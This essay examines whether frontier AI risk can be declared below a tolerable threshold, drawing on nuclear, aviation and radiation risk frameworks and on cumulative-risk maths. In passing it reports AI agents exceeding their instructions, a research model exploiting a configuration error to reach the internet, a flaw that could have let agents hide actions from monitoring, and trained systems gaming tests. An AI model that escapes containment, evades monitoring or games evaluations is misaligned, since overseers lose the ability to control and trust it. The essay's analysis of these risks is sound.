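# Whether risk from advanced AI can fall below a safety threshold and be declared controlled

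## What it means to declare AI risk controlled

People who run dangerous technology, such as reactors, airliners or chemical plants, usually work towards a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. They let a plant or an aircraft operate when its risk is below that level, and they keep checking it afterwards. People in AI safety disagree about whether this approach can work for very capable AI systems. Some writers think a technology that could end human civilisation, runs on worldwide networks and can copy itself will never be safe enough for anyone to declare the danger under control. Risk managers reply that no hazardous industry has ever reached zero risk, and that societies instead set tolerable levels of risk and keep hazards below them.

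Yampolskiy (2022) states the first view most bluntly in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level.

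The two sides partly agree. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe. An engineer who certifies aircraft would readily accept that, since no aircraft is 100% safe either. But the engineer would object to Yampolskiy's next step, which is that anything short of 100% is insufficient when extinction is possible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much risk people should accept, and a proof that perfect safety is impossible doesn't settle that.

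### Risk, hazard and what remains

The standard vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether a hazardous event happens, and how likely people are to avoid or limit the harm. A bottle of acid is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on a kitchen table, but the risk is much greater on the table because people are more exposed to it.

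ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than as the absence of risk, because they hold that every product has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The tolerable level is whatever society, going by its current values, accepts in a given context. A car that counted as safe in 1960 may therefore not count as safe today, even if the car itself is unchanged, because people have come to expect more of cars. ISO/IEC also advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safety" as an assurance that nothing can go wrong.

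Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model or pass it on. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a task over many steps, running code or visiting websites by itself. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

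AI developers also talk about marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to what would exist without it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure it against different baselines, including human performance, a competitor's model and the company's own previous model. If each of ten releases adds a tenth of the total risk that people would tolerate, each looks harmless by itself, but together they reach the limit. Absolute risk can therefore rise across the industry without anyone noticing. Anyone declaring the risk controlled has to specify what the declaration covers, such as one model in one use or everything that all developers have released so far.

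### Three things called a threshold

People use the word "threshold" for three things. One is an *acceptance threshold*, a level of risk below which the people responsible agree to live with a hazard. For example, the law in many countries forbids car tyres with less than 1.6 millimetres of tread. Legislators know that tyres just above the limit grip worse than new ones, but they decided that the public could live with the difference.

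Many cars also show a warning when the air outside cools to about 3 or 4 degrees Celsius, and the driver should then slow down. That temperature reading is a *trigger threshold*, a capability or event that calls for more safeguards when reached. Driving can still be dangerous when the warning is off, because the tyres may be bald or a shaded bridge may have frozen overnight.

A *critical point* is the value at which a process changes its behaviour by itself, whatever limits the law sets. Water, for example, freezes at zero degrees Celsius. For an infection, or a program that copies itself from machine to machine, the critical point is the spreading rate above which it persists and below which it dies out.

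Arguments go wrong when they switch from one of these to another, most often from a trigger for new safeguards to a standard for acceptable risk. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can help a novice build a weapon, tests a new model, and finds that it can't. The test shows that those safeguards aren't due yet, but not whether the public would accept the risk from the model once millions of people use it for their own purposes. Ziosi and colleagues think this mistake is common practice. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as their acceptance criteria, where aviation or nuclear power would use a probability of harm. Capability thresholds capture only the possibility of harm and often leave out the circumstances, such as which attackers are around.

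A recent proposal from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would require both trigger and acceptance thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would have to show that enough safeguards are in place before they pass each capability threshold, and that they would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. These capability thresholds are trigger thresholds. Deciding what counts as "enough" also requires an acceptance threshold, a level of remaining risk that people would agree to, which can't be determined from a perplexity score.

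Another mistake is to treat the critical point as the limit of tolerable risk. Suppose an infection on a certain kind of network persists at any spreading rate above zero, so that there is no critical point to stay below. There can still be a tolerable level of risk, just as people tolerate the common cold even though it persists. Conversely, an outbreak that is certain to die out can still do terrible damage first.

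### Four questions

Asking whether AI risk can be declared controlled involves four questions: whether a tolerable level of risk exists, whether people can bring the risk below that level and keep it there, whether they can show that they have, and who may declare the risk controlled.

Whether any level of risk is tolerable depends mostly on values. ISO/IEC list several ways to decide, including the current values of society, cost-effectiveness, and a balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable. A person who holds that any chance of extinction is intolerable is making a value judgment that measurement cannot refute.

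Reducing the risk is an engineering problem, and the guide gives a procedure for it. Designers identify the likely users, the intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then identify each hazard over the product's whole life, from installation to disposal, and estimate and evaluate the risk. If the risk is not tolerable, they reduce it until it is. This assumes that the risk will eventually become tolerable, which some writers on AI deny. The disposal stage also fits AI poorly, because nobody can scrap model weights that strangers have already downloaded.

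A system's risk may be below the tolerable level even if nobody can demonstrate it, and extensive test results don't guarantee that the risk is that low. Other industries usually demonstrate safety with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and worry that they could create a false sense of safety for frontier AI.

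Declaring AI risk controlled also raises the question of who has the authority to do so. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI had no such arrangement in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI both set the condition for resuming its own training and judged whether it had met it. The company had paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that September. Condon reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training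 on 1 October.

The wider review included a separate pilot earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The company's November post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but as Constantin noted, it does not say who would check that labs follow the rules or what would happen to a lab that broke them.

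### Eliminated, solved, monitored

Here, "controlled" means that the residual risk is below an acceptance threshold and that somebody is keeping it there. People often use stronger or weaker words instead.

Eliminating a risk means removing the hazard entirely. For superintelligence, that would mean having none, which OpenAI's leaders say they would prefer to building it in a way that gives up human control. A risk doesn't have to be eliminated to be declared controlled.

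A solved problem is one that needs no further work. Yampolskiy gives the example of a simple AI program that plays tic-tac-toe and never changes, and whose source code a person can check completely. Many people in AI safety doubt that frontier AI will ever be like this. Writers who approach the subject through complex systems tend to expect indefinite management, with continuous coordinated effort and strategies that change with circumstances. Ziosi and colleagues likewise include among their open problems some challenges that people will have to manage constantly and may never fully solve.

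AI risk will probably always need managing, but this gives less support to the pessimists than it seems to. Airliners need maintenance for as long as they fly, and nobody would call the risk of flying solved, yet regulators let them fly and passengers board. AI risk could likewise be under control even if the work of controlling it never ends, but a declaration to that effect would stay valid only while that work continued.

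Monitoring is weaker than control. Volcanologists, for example, monitor volcanoes they cannot control. With AI, control may require monitoring, and the OpenAI proposal would make its first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Even monitoring is not guaranteed, since one of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

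How long a declaration lasts matters as much as its wording. "The risk from AI is under control" has no expiry date and covers systems that nobody has built. "This model, with these safeguards and for this use, is below the agreed level" lapses when the developer changes the model or releases the next one. It can lapse sooner, because users find ways to get more capability from a model after testing ends. Ziosi and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin partly for this reason. They also mention proposals for safety cases that cover only a limited period of use, called a deployment window. OpenAI's declaration in October was also one that would lapse, and the company had already said that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

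### The claim in steps

The case against any declaration has several parts, which different writers stress to different degrees. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The worst outcome, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is irreversible.
2. Exposure to that outcome continues for as long as the technology exists, with no end date.
3. AI systems connect to each other and to much else that runs on networks, so a local failure can spread.
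4. Once copies of a model are loose, nobody can recall them all.
5. Nobody can verify that the probability of the worst outcome is as small as it would have to be.
6. Therefore no declaration that the risk is below a safety threshold is warranted.

Irreversibility and indefinite exposure alone do little to show that a risk cannot be declared controlled. The impact of a large enough asteroid would also be irreversible, and people will be exposed to asteroids indefinitely, but astronomers can count craters and survey the sky, so they can say with some confidence that such impacts are extremely rare. AI has no comparable record. Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control as a risk that is hard to estimate because relevant historical data do not exist.

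The conclusion follows from the premise about verification and the unstated assumption that nobody should declare what nobody can verify. Irreversibility lowers the acceptable probability to a level that is hard to verify. The premises about connection and copying give reasons to think that the risk is high or will not stay low, but a reader could reject both and still accept the conclusion. Someone who accepts them in general could also make an exception for a particular case, such as a model whose weights have never left one secure building, where the problem of recall has not yet arisen.

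The strong version of the claim is that it is impossible in principle to justify declaring AI risk controlled, and the weak version is only that present evidence does not justify it. Yampolskiy quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that helps to separate the two. "Impossible" can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense.

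Yampolskiy is the clearest holder of the strong version, that safe AI can be proved impossible. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks humanity will get only one chance to get it right. Arguments from the theory of computation that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible also belong to the strong version. In a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky objects that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every approach that anybody will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Even a flawless proof would show only that AI cannot be perfectly safe, and a person would still have to argue separately that anything less than perfect safety is unacceptable.

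The weak version is much easier to defend. A company that has halted training twice in three months and expects to do so again can hardly announce that the risk is under control. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, holds something close to this version. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and in a series of lectures that November he argued that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes to work. People who hold this logically weaker position can still be very worried. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He would probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters more. That advice assumes that risk management could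 one day be good enough. If Yampolskiy is right, it never will be, and a slowdown would delay the risk without ever allowing anyone to declare it controlled.

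## Tolerable risk in nuclear power, aviation and radiation protection

The main argument for an acceptance threshold is that other industries already work with one. Reactors have melted down and airliners have crashed, but governments still license both, after deciding how rare such accidents have to be.

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He thought that judgment should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

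Like ISO/IEC, HSE assumes that some risk always remains. It calls a risk tolerable if people are willing to live with it in return for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people would take largely as it is.

### The British framework

The framework sorts hazards by their yearly chance of killing a given person, usually a hypothetical one who lives or works where the danger is greatest.

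In the unacceptable region, the operator has to lower the risk or stop, whatever the benefits. For workers, this region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. HSE chose that figure because it was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a higher risk. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year, which happened to be about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

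Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable. That is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which few people worry about. Operators whose risks are this low can usually satisfy inspectors by following good practice, although HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, adds that the practice must be up to date and relevant to the site.

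Between these two regions, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Even if its risk is under the upper limit, the operator has to show, for its own site, that it has taken every further precaution except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose that 100 people work near a chemical tank, and that a better valve would cut each person's annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. On average the valve would prevent 0.2 deaths. HSE's 2001 framework for industry in general, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the valve would be worth £200,000. The company couldn't refuse to fit it merely because it cost £250,000, which is only slightly more than it is worth, but probably could if it cost £20 million. The nearer the risk is to the upper limit, the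 more the company has to spend.

Most of the safety comes from this duty, because the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 per year, roughly one-twentieth of the limit for workers. If regulators had only set the limit, builders could have let their sites become far more dangerous without exceeding it. Adopting the limit for another technology without the duty would leave out the more useful part.

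The standard also tightens over time. After a later inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year for the public near new nuclear stations, because new designs could achieve it. Owners of older stations have to justify keeping them open in periodic reviews, and the stations close when the owners can't or won't pay for the improvements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, still says the tolerability of risk is "at the heart of our framework".

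The British upper limit is a conditional acceptance threshold. People agree to live with a hazard below it only as long as the operator keeps reducing the risk.

### Reactors, airliners and accidents that kill many people

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to the risks that people near a nuclear plant already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer.

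Nobody could measure such small additions by counting deaths, so engineers work with events inside the plant instead. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of several industries, gives the American limits per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) as 1 in 10,000 for damage to the reactor core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. If 100 reactors ran exactly at the limit for core damage, there would be about one such accident a century. The limit for a release is a hundred times stricter because a core can melt without much radioactivity leaving the building, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

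France sets its limit for core damage at 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the American limit, though French and American reactors work on much the same principles. So each country had to choose its limit rather than derive it from reactor physics.

The best-known risk limit in aviation is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the US Federal Aviation Administration applies this limit to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

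European and American guidance on certifying airliners explains where the figure came from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Officials wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The hundred was a convenient guess, and prototypes aren't flown for a billion hours to check the result, but the calculation started from a real accident rate that passengers were already exposed to.

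All these limits leave out how many people one accident would kill. A thousand separate deaths on the roads and a thousand deaths in one explosion add the same amount to the average person's risk, but people react very differently to them. To account for this, regulators plot how often accidents would kill N or more people on a graph called an FN-curve. The limit on this graph slopes downwards, so the more people an accident would kill, the rarer it has to be.

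HSE fixed one point on its line using Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames close to homes. After improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. From that case HSE derived a limit for any single large site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, one that kills 500 should happen no more than once in 50,000 years. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare.

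A limit on the risk from each site doesn't determine how many sites there should be. HSE estimated that between 20 and 50 modern reactors would together have about the same chance of killing hundreds of people as the Canvey plants did. It wrote that there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but admitted that it couldn't say what that number was. It continued to limit the risk from each plant. AI developers face the same problem when each measures only the marginal risk of its own next model.

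### A dose limit without a safe dose

Radiation protection is the clearest case of a tolerable level for a hazard that, as far as regulators assume, has no safe level.

High doses of radiation cause cancer, and researchers learned how often by studying people such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and patients who had radiation treatment. At low doses the effect is too small to detect. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, which makes a very small increase hard to find.

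Regulators fill this gap with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in direct proportion to its size. The model therefore sets no threshold below which radiation is harmless.

Yet the same regulators set a dose limit. American rules let licensed nuclear operations expose a member of the public to 0.1 rem per year, which is 1 millisievert (mSv) in international units. HSE reckoned the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for every millisievert. The conversion takes one line:

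1 mSv per year × 5 in 100,000 per mSv = 5 in 100,000 per year, or 1 in 20,000 per year

Any death usually comes decades after the dose, so the result means that each year at the limit adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. HSE treats this as a yearly risk so that people can compare it with other dangers. Receiving the full 1 mSv every year for 70 years would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer, already about 25%, by about 0.35 percentage points.

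A risk of 1 in 20,000 per year is half the British upper limit for the public, and fifty times the level that counts as broadly acceptable. It falls well inside the region where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonable. The same conversion works for other doses:

| Source of the dose | Dose per year | Added risk of fatal cancer per year of exposure |
|---|---|---|
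| Living within a few miles of an American nuclear plant | 0.001 mSv | 1 in 20 million |
| American limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average natural radiation in Britain | 2 mSv | 1 in 10,000 |
| Radon gas in homes in parts of Cornwall | 10 to 20 mSv | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

The figure for people near a nuclear plant comes from Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), and those for Britain come from HSE.

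"No dose is safe" is a claim about biology. To conclude that no dose is tolerable, a person would also have to believe that people should not put up with any risk, however small. Hardly anyone lives that way. A family that moves to Cornwall for the beaches may receive ten times the dose from radon that a regulator would allow a power station to give them. They may not know about the radon, but many people who do know stay.

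Some scientists reject the biological claim. Reason describes a report by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who argue that cells repair the damage from low doses. They would keep a public limit but raise it to 5 mSv. If the linear model is right, that dose would carry a risk of 1 in 4,000 per year, which is above the British upper limit. If the researchers are right about the repair, it would do little or no harm.

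In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and to consider fixed radiation limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission considered a threshold below which radiation would count as categorically safe, but rejected it because the evidence didn't support one. The commission kept the linear model and the existing public limit, but proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP.

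Ho Nieh, the chairman of the NRC, compared ALARA to a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit with a second rule telling drivers to go as slowly as is reasonably achievable, so that nobody would know whether to drive at 50 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. Texas Public Radio, which reported both comments, said the change could take effect early in 2027.

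The table shows that people near American nuclear plants receive about a thousandth of the dose that the limit allows. ALARA may not be the only reason, but the limit alone can't explain doses that low.

### Where the numbers come from

Many of these figures began as comparisons with risks that people already ran, such as mining, driving or flying in older airliners. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made such comparisons into a formal method in a 1969 article in *Science*. He assumed that a society with long experience of a technology reaches a reasonable balance between its risks and benefits, so he could infer what people find acceptable from accident statistics. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as the supply of electricity.

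The size of Starr's ratio is open to doubt, but regulators do take consent into account. The British limit for workers is ten times the limit for the public. Workers are paid and can, at least in principle, leave, while people who live downwind of the plant may have had no say.

Starr's assumption is the weak part of his method, because people may put up with a risk they don't know about or have no better alternative to. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues went deeper in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), where they argued that people never accept a risk by itself, only an option that comes with a risk, a cost and a benefit. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% chance of death has decided that the operation is better than the disease. If a safer pill worked as well, the same 1% risk would be unacceptable.

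British regulators seem to tolerate more risk where avoiding it would cost more. HSE will tolerate a risk of up to 100 in a million per year for members of the public near an existing plant, but it advises against building most new housing where the risk is above 10 in a million. A death would be just as bad in either place, but moving an existing plant or town costs far more than building new houses somewhere else.

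Public feeling also affects how strictly a risk is regulated. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historical risk of death from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved formal licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The government still introduced licences for adventure activities after a public consultation showed support. Parents who entrust their children to a company expect a very high standard of care, and an average death rate doesn't measure that expectation.

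So a number such as 1 in 10,000 reflects judgments about fairness, cost, benefit and what else could be done. HSE says that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

If Fischhoff and colleagues are right, how much risk from frontier AI is tolerable depends on the alternatives. A chance of disaster that might be worth accepting to escape a worse danger could be indefensible if developers could get most of the benefits from weaker systems, or from the same systems ten years later.

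The British approach also allows regulators to refuse a risk outright. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Yampolskiy would include human extinction among these. A regulator who agreed would have to ban advanced AI rather than look for a safe enough version, and would also have to explain why people tolerate other small chances of extinction, such as those from keeping nuclear weapons.

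### Carrying the method over to AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and people from nuclear power and aviation to discuss whether AI could have limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises the talks, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that the risks of frontier AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

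The reply is accurate about the history. The safety engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit line for reactor accidents in 1967, only about a decade after Britain's first nuclear power station opened. Even in the 1990s, HSE had too little data to estimate how often operators would misunderstand what a reactor was doing and switch off the wrong safety system. It judged that good design could keep such mistakes from increasing the chance of a large release tenfold, and it went ahead on that basis. Regulators didn't wait for complete data, and it would be odd to require it only for AI.

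Risk estimates for nuclear reactors and radiation drew on data that nobody has for advanced AI. A reactor consists of pumps, valves and pipes, and engineers already knew the failure rates of many of these parts from other plants, so they could combine those rates into an estimate for the whole reactor. For radiation, regulators had a measured link between high doses and cancer, which they could extrapolate to lower doses. Nobody has a list of the parts of a large AI model with a failure rate for each, and AI has no equivalent of a dose. A regulator who halves a radiation dose can say roughly how the risk changes, but nobody knows how much the risk falls if a developer runs half as many copies of a model. Ziosi and colleagues mention several attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI, but they describe the use of established risk management on frontier AI as comparatively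 limited so far.

Other industries also got much of their data from disasters. Behrens and Özcan found that several of them adopted limits surprisingly late, often after an accident that shocked the public. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several major dam failures that decade, including Teton Dam in 1976. Behrens and Özcan want AI to have limits before its first disaster, which is sensible, but those limits would lack the evidence that made the older ones credible.

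Reactors also change slowly. An operator may run the same design for forty years, and the British regulator assesses any significant modification in the same way as the original design. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so evidence about one model may be out of date before anyone has gathered enough of it. This makes it hard to write a lasting limit on capability, but is less of a problem for a limit on risk. HSE didn't know how dangerous future reactors would be either, and it expected the country to decide on new stations one at a time.

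The size of the worst case is a harder problem, and limits on individual risk are not enough to deal with it. Suppose that AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year, which is the British upper limit for a member of the public, but the expected number of deaths would be about 800,000 per year.

Limits on large accidents give an equally strange answer in the other direction. HSE's line passes through one accident killing 50 people every 5,000 years. If it continued to eight billion deaths, with ten times the deaths always ten times as rare, extinction would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in 100 million years, thousands of times more often than that limit would allow. HSE did not intend the line to be extended this far, and warned that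 it might not suit even a burst dam. People can still choose a tolerable level for extinction risk, but they will have to argue for it directly, because the existing formulas don't supply one.

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a developer builds a system, tests it, and releases it only if it passes. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this approach fails for advanced AI because nobody can yet reliably evaluate the safety of a finished system, and because a system can do serious harm before its release. The approach works for cars because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road.

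His two small examples of unreliable tests involve systems that adapted to the test, which an aircraft wing can't do. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another experiment, simulated organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped replicating there, which kept the researcher from removing the fast replicators.

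Harm before release has also become easier to picture since he wrote, because the OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September 2026 was still a research model.

Korzekwa thinks product safety rules could form part of a good system, especially early on, though he says he is no expert on how they work in other industries. Nuclear licensing differs a good deal from the model he criticises. A British operator needs a licence before construction starts, and then the regulator's consent for important steps in building, testing and starting the reactor. Once it is running, inspectors keep visiting and can order changes. A government could similarly require permission before a large AI training run and again before the model gets access to the internet.

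That would address much of his objection about timing, but not his objection about testing. A nuclear inspector knows which measurements would reveal a dangerous reactor, so she can tell when to refuse consent. An inspector at an AI company would have the same power to refuse, but no reliable way yet to tell when to do so.

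## Irreversible harm and risk that adds up over time

Nuclear and aviation regulators mostly express their limits as rates, such as one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. A rate suits accidents that can happen more than once. After Three Mile Island, American engineers could study what had gone wrong and change how they ran their other reactors. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, and no later benefit could make up for it. Insurers and gamblers call this kind of loss "ruin" because they cannot continue after it.

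Suppose a country expects a technology to cause one recoverable disaster every thousand years. It can compare the damage with the technology's benefits in the other 999 years and decide to accept the risk. If the disaster would end the country, the average number per thousand years is much less useful than the chance that the disaster ever happens, because it could happen only once.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

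The probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened yet, is the hazard rate. The probability that catastrophe happens at least once over a whole period is the cumulative risk. If the hazard rate is p every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

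At a hazard rate of 0.1% per year, the cumulative risk is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The thousand-year figure is lower than the 100% you get by adding the yearly rates because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived until then.

The British upper limit for the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 per year, adds up to about 0.8% over an 80-year life, and people eventually die of other causes anyway. A civilisation has no natural lifespan. At the same annual risk, its cumulative risk would reach 63% after 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm. Keeping the total below 1% over that period would require an annual risk of about one in a million.

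The same formula covers several developers, counting one chance of catastrophe per developer per year. Twenty developers at 0.1% a year each have 200 such chances in a decade, so the total risk is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Each company could truthfully report that its own systems carried a risk of only about 1% over the decade. No company could lower the total much by itself, since closing one would reduce it only to about 17%.

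That calculation assumes the developers' failures are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed method and would all fail in the same year, twenty developers would pose no more risk than one, and the total for the decade would be 1%. The real figure is probably in between, since developers copy each other's methods but run different systems for different customers.

The formula also assumes that the chance of disaster is independent each year. Some of the uncertainty about AI may instead be doubt about a single fact, such as whether a certain way of training AI is safe. Suppose people think the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero, if the method is safe, or 0.2%, if it isn't. Their estimate for the first year is 0.1%, as before. But the cumulative risk over a thousand years is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, because there is an even chance that the method is safe. Anyone who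 uses a yearly estimate to calculate long-term risk from AI should therefore know whether it describes a recurring danger or doubt about a single fact. AI probably involves both, because new models with new methods bring new dangers.

### When the total stays bounded

Cumulative risk doesn't have to creep up to 100%. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade. The first decade contributes about 1%, the next about 0.5%, and so on:

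1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 2%

The total never goes above 2%, even over a million years, although no single year is ever free of risk.

A falling hazard rate doesn't always prevent eventual catastrophe. If the rate fell from 0.1% towards 0.05% but never went lower, catastrophe would still be certain eventually. In an intermediate case, the risk might be 1% in the first decade, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, as it would be with a constant hazard rate, but the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be only about 7%, so people living with the risk would much prefer this case.

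Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential), uses the term existential security for a state in which this risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020) explains in *What is existential security?* that the yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either keep falling on average or be extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend is not quite the right test, because a yearly risk that falls but levels off at 0.05% still adds up over time. Aird also gives a definition that avoids this problem by requiring the total existential risk across all time to be low.

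An acceptance threshold of, say, 0.01% per year therefore does not limit the total risk over the whole future. Two technologies could both meet it today and have very different total risks, depending on how their hazard rates change afterwards. To limit the total, a regulator would need either a yearly limit that tightened on a schedule or an end date for the exposure. HSE's framework has tightened over time, but only as fast as new designs allowed.

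People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much a temporary reduction in risk lowers the cumulative risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises writers who focus on cumulative risk when they should look at the risk in each period. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and a government removes the risk entirely for ten years, the cumulative risk over a thousand years falls only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A pause in AI development would do little to reduce long-run risk unless it also lowered the risk after it ended.

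### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy thinks the hazard rate can't fall far enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2024 interview, he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments from hundreds of conversations on that podcast into premises, including some that the speakers had left unstated. Their version of Yampolskiy's argument, with the conclusion of his 2022 paper added as a last step, runs roughly as follows:

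1. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will keep meeting new situations and malicious people.
2. A failure that destroys humanity allows no second chance.
3. Permanent safety would therefore require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs at the first attempt, and none for a hundred years or more.
4. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
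5. Checks on software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software can change itself or store parts of its code elsewhere.
6. So nobody can guarantee permanent safety.
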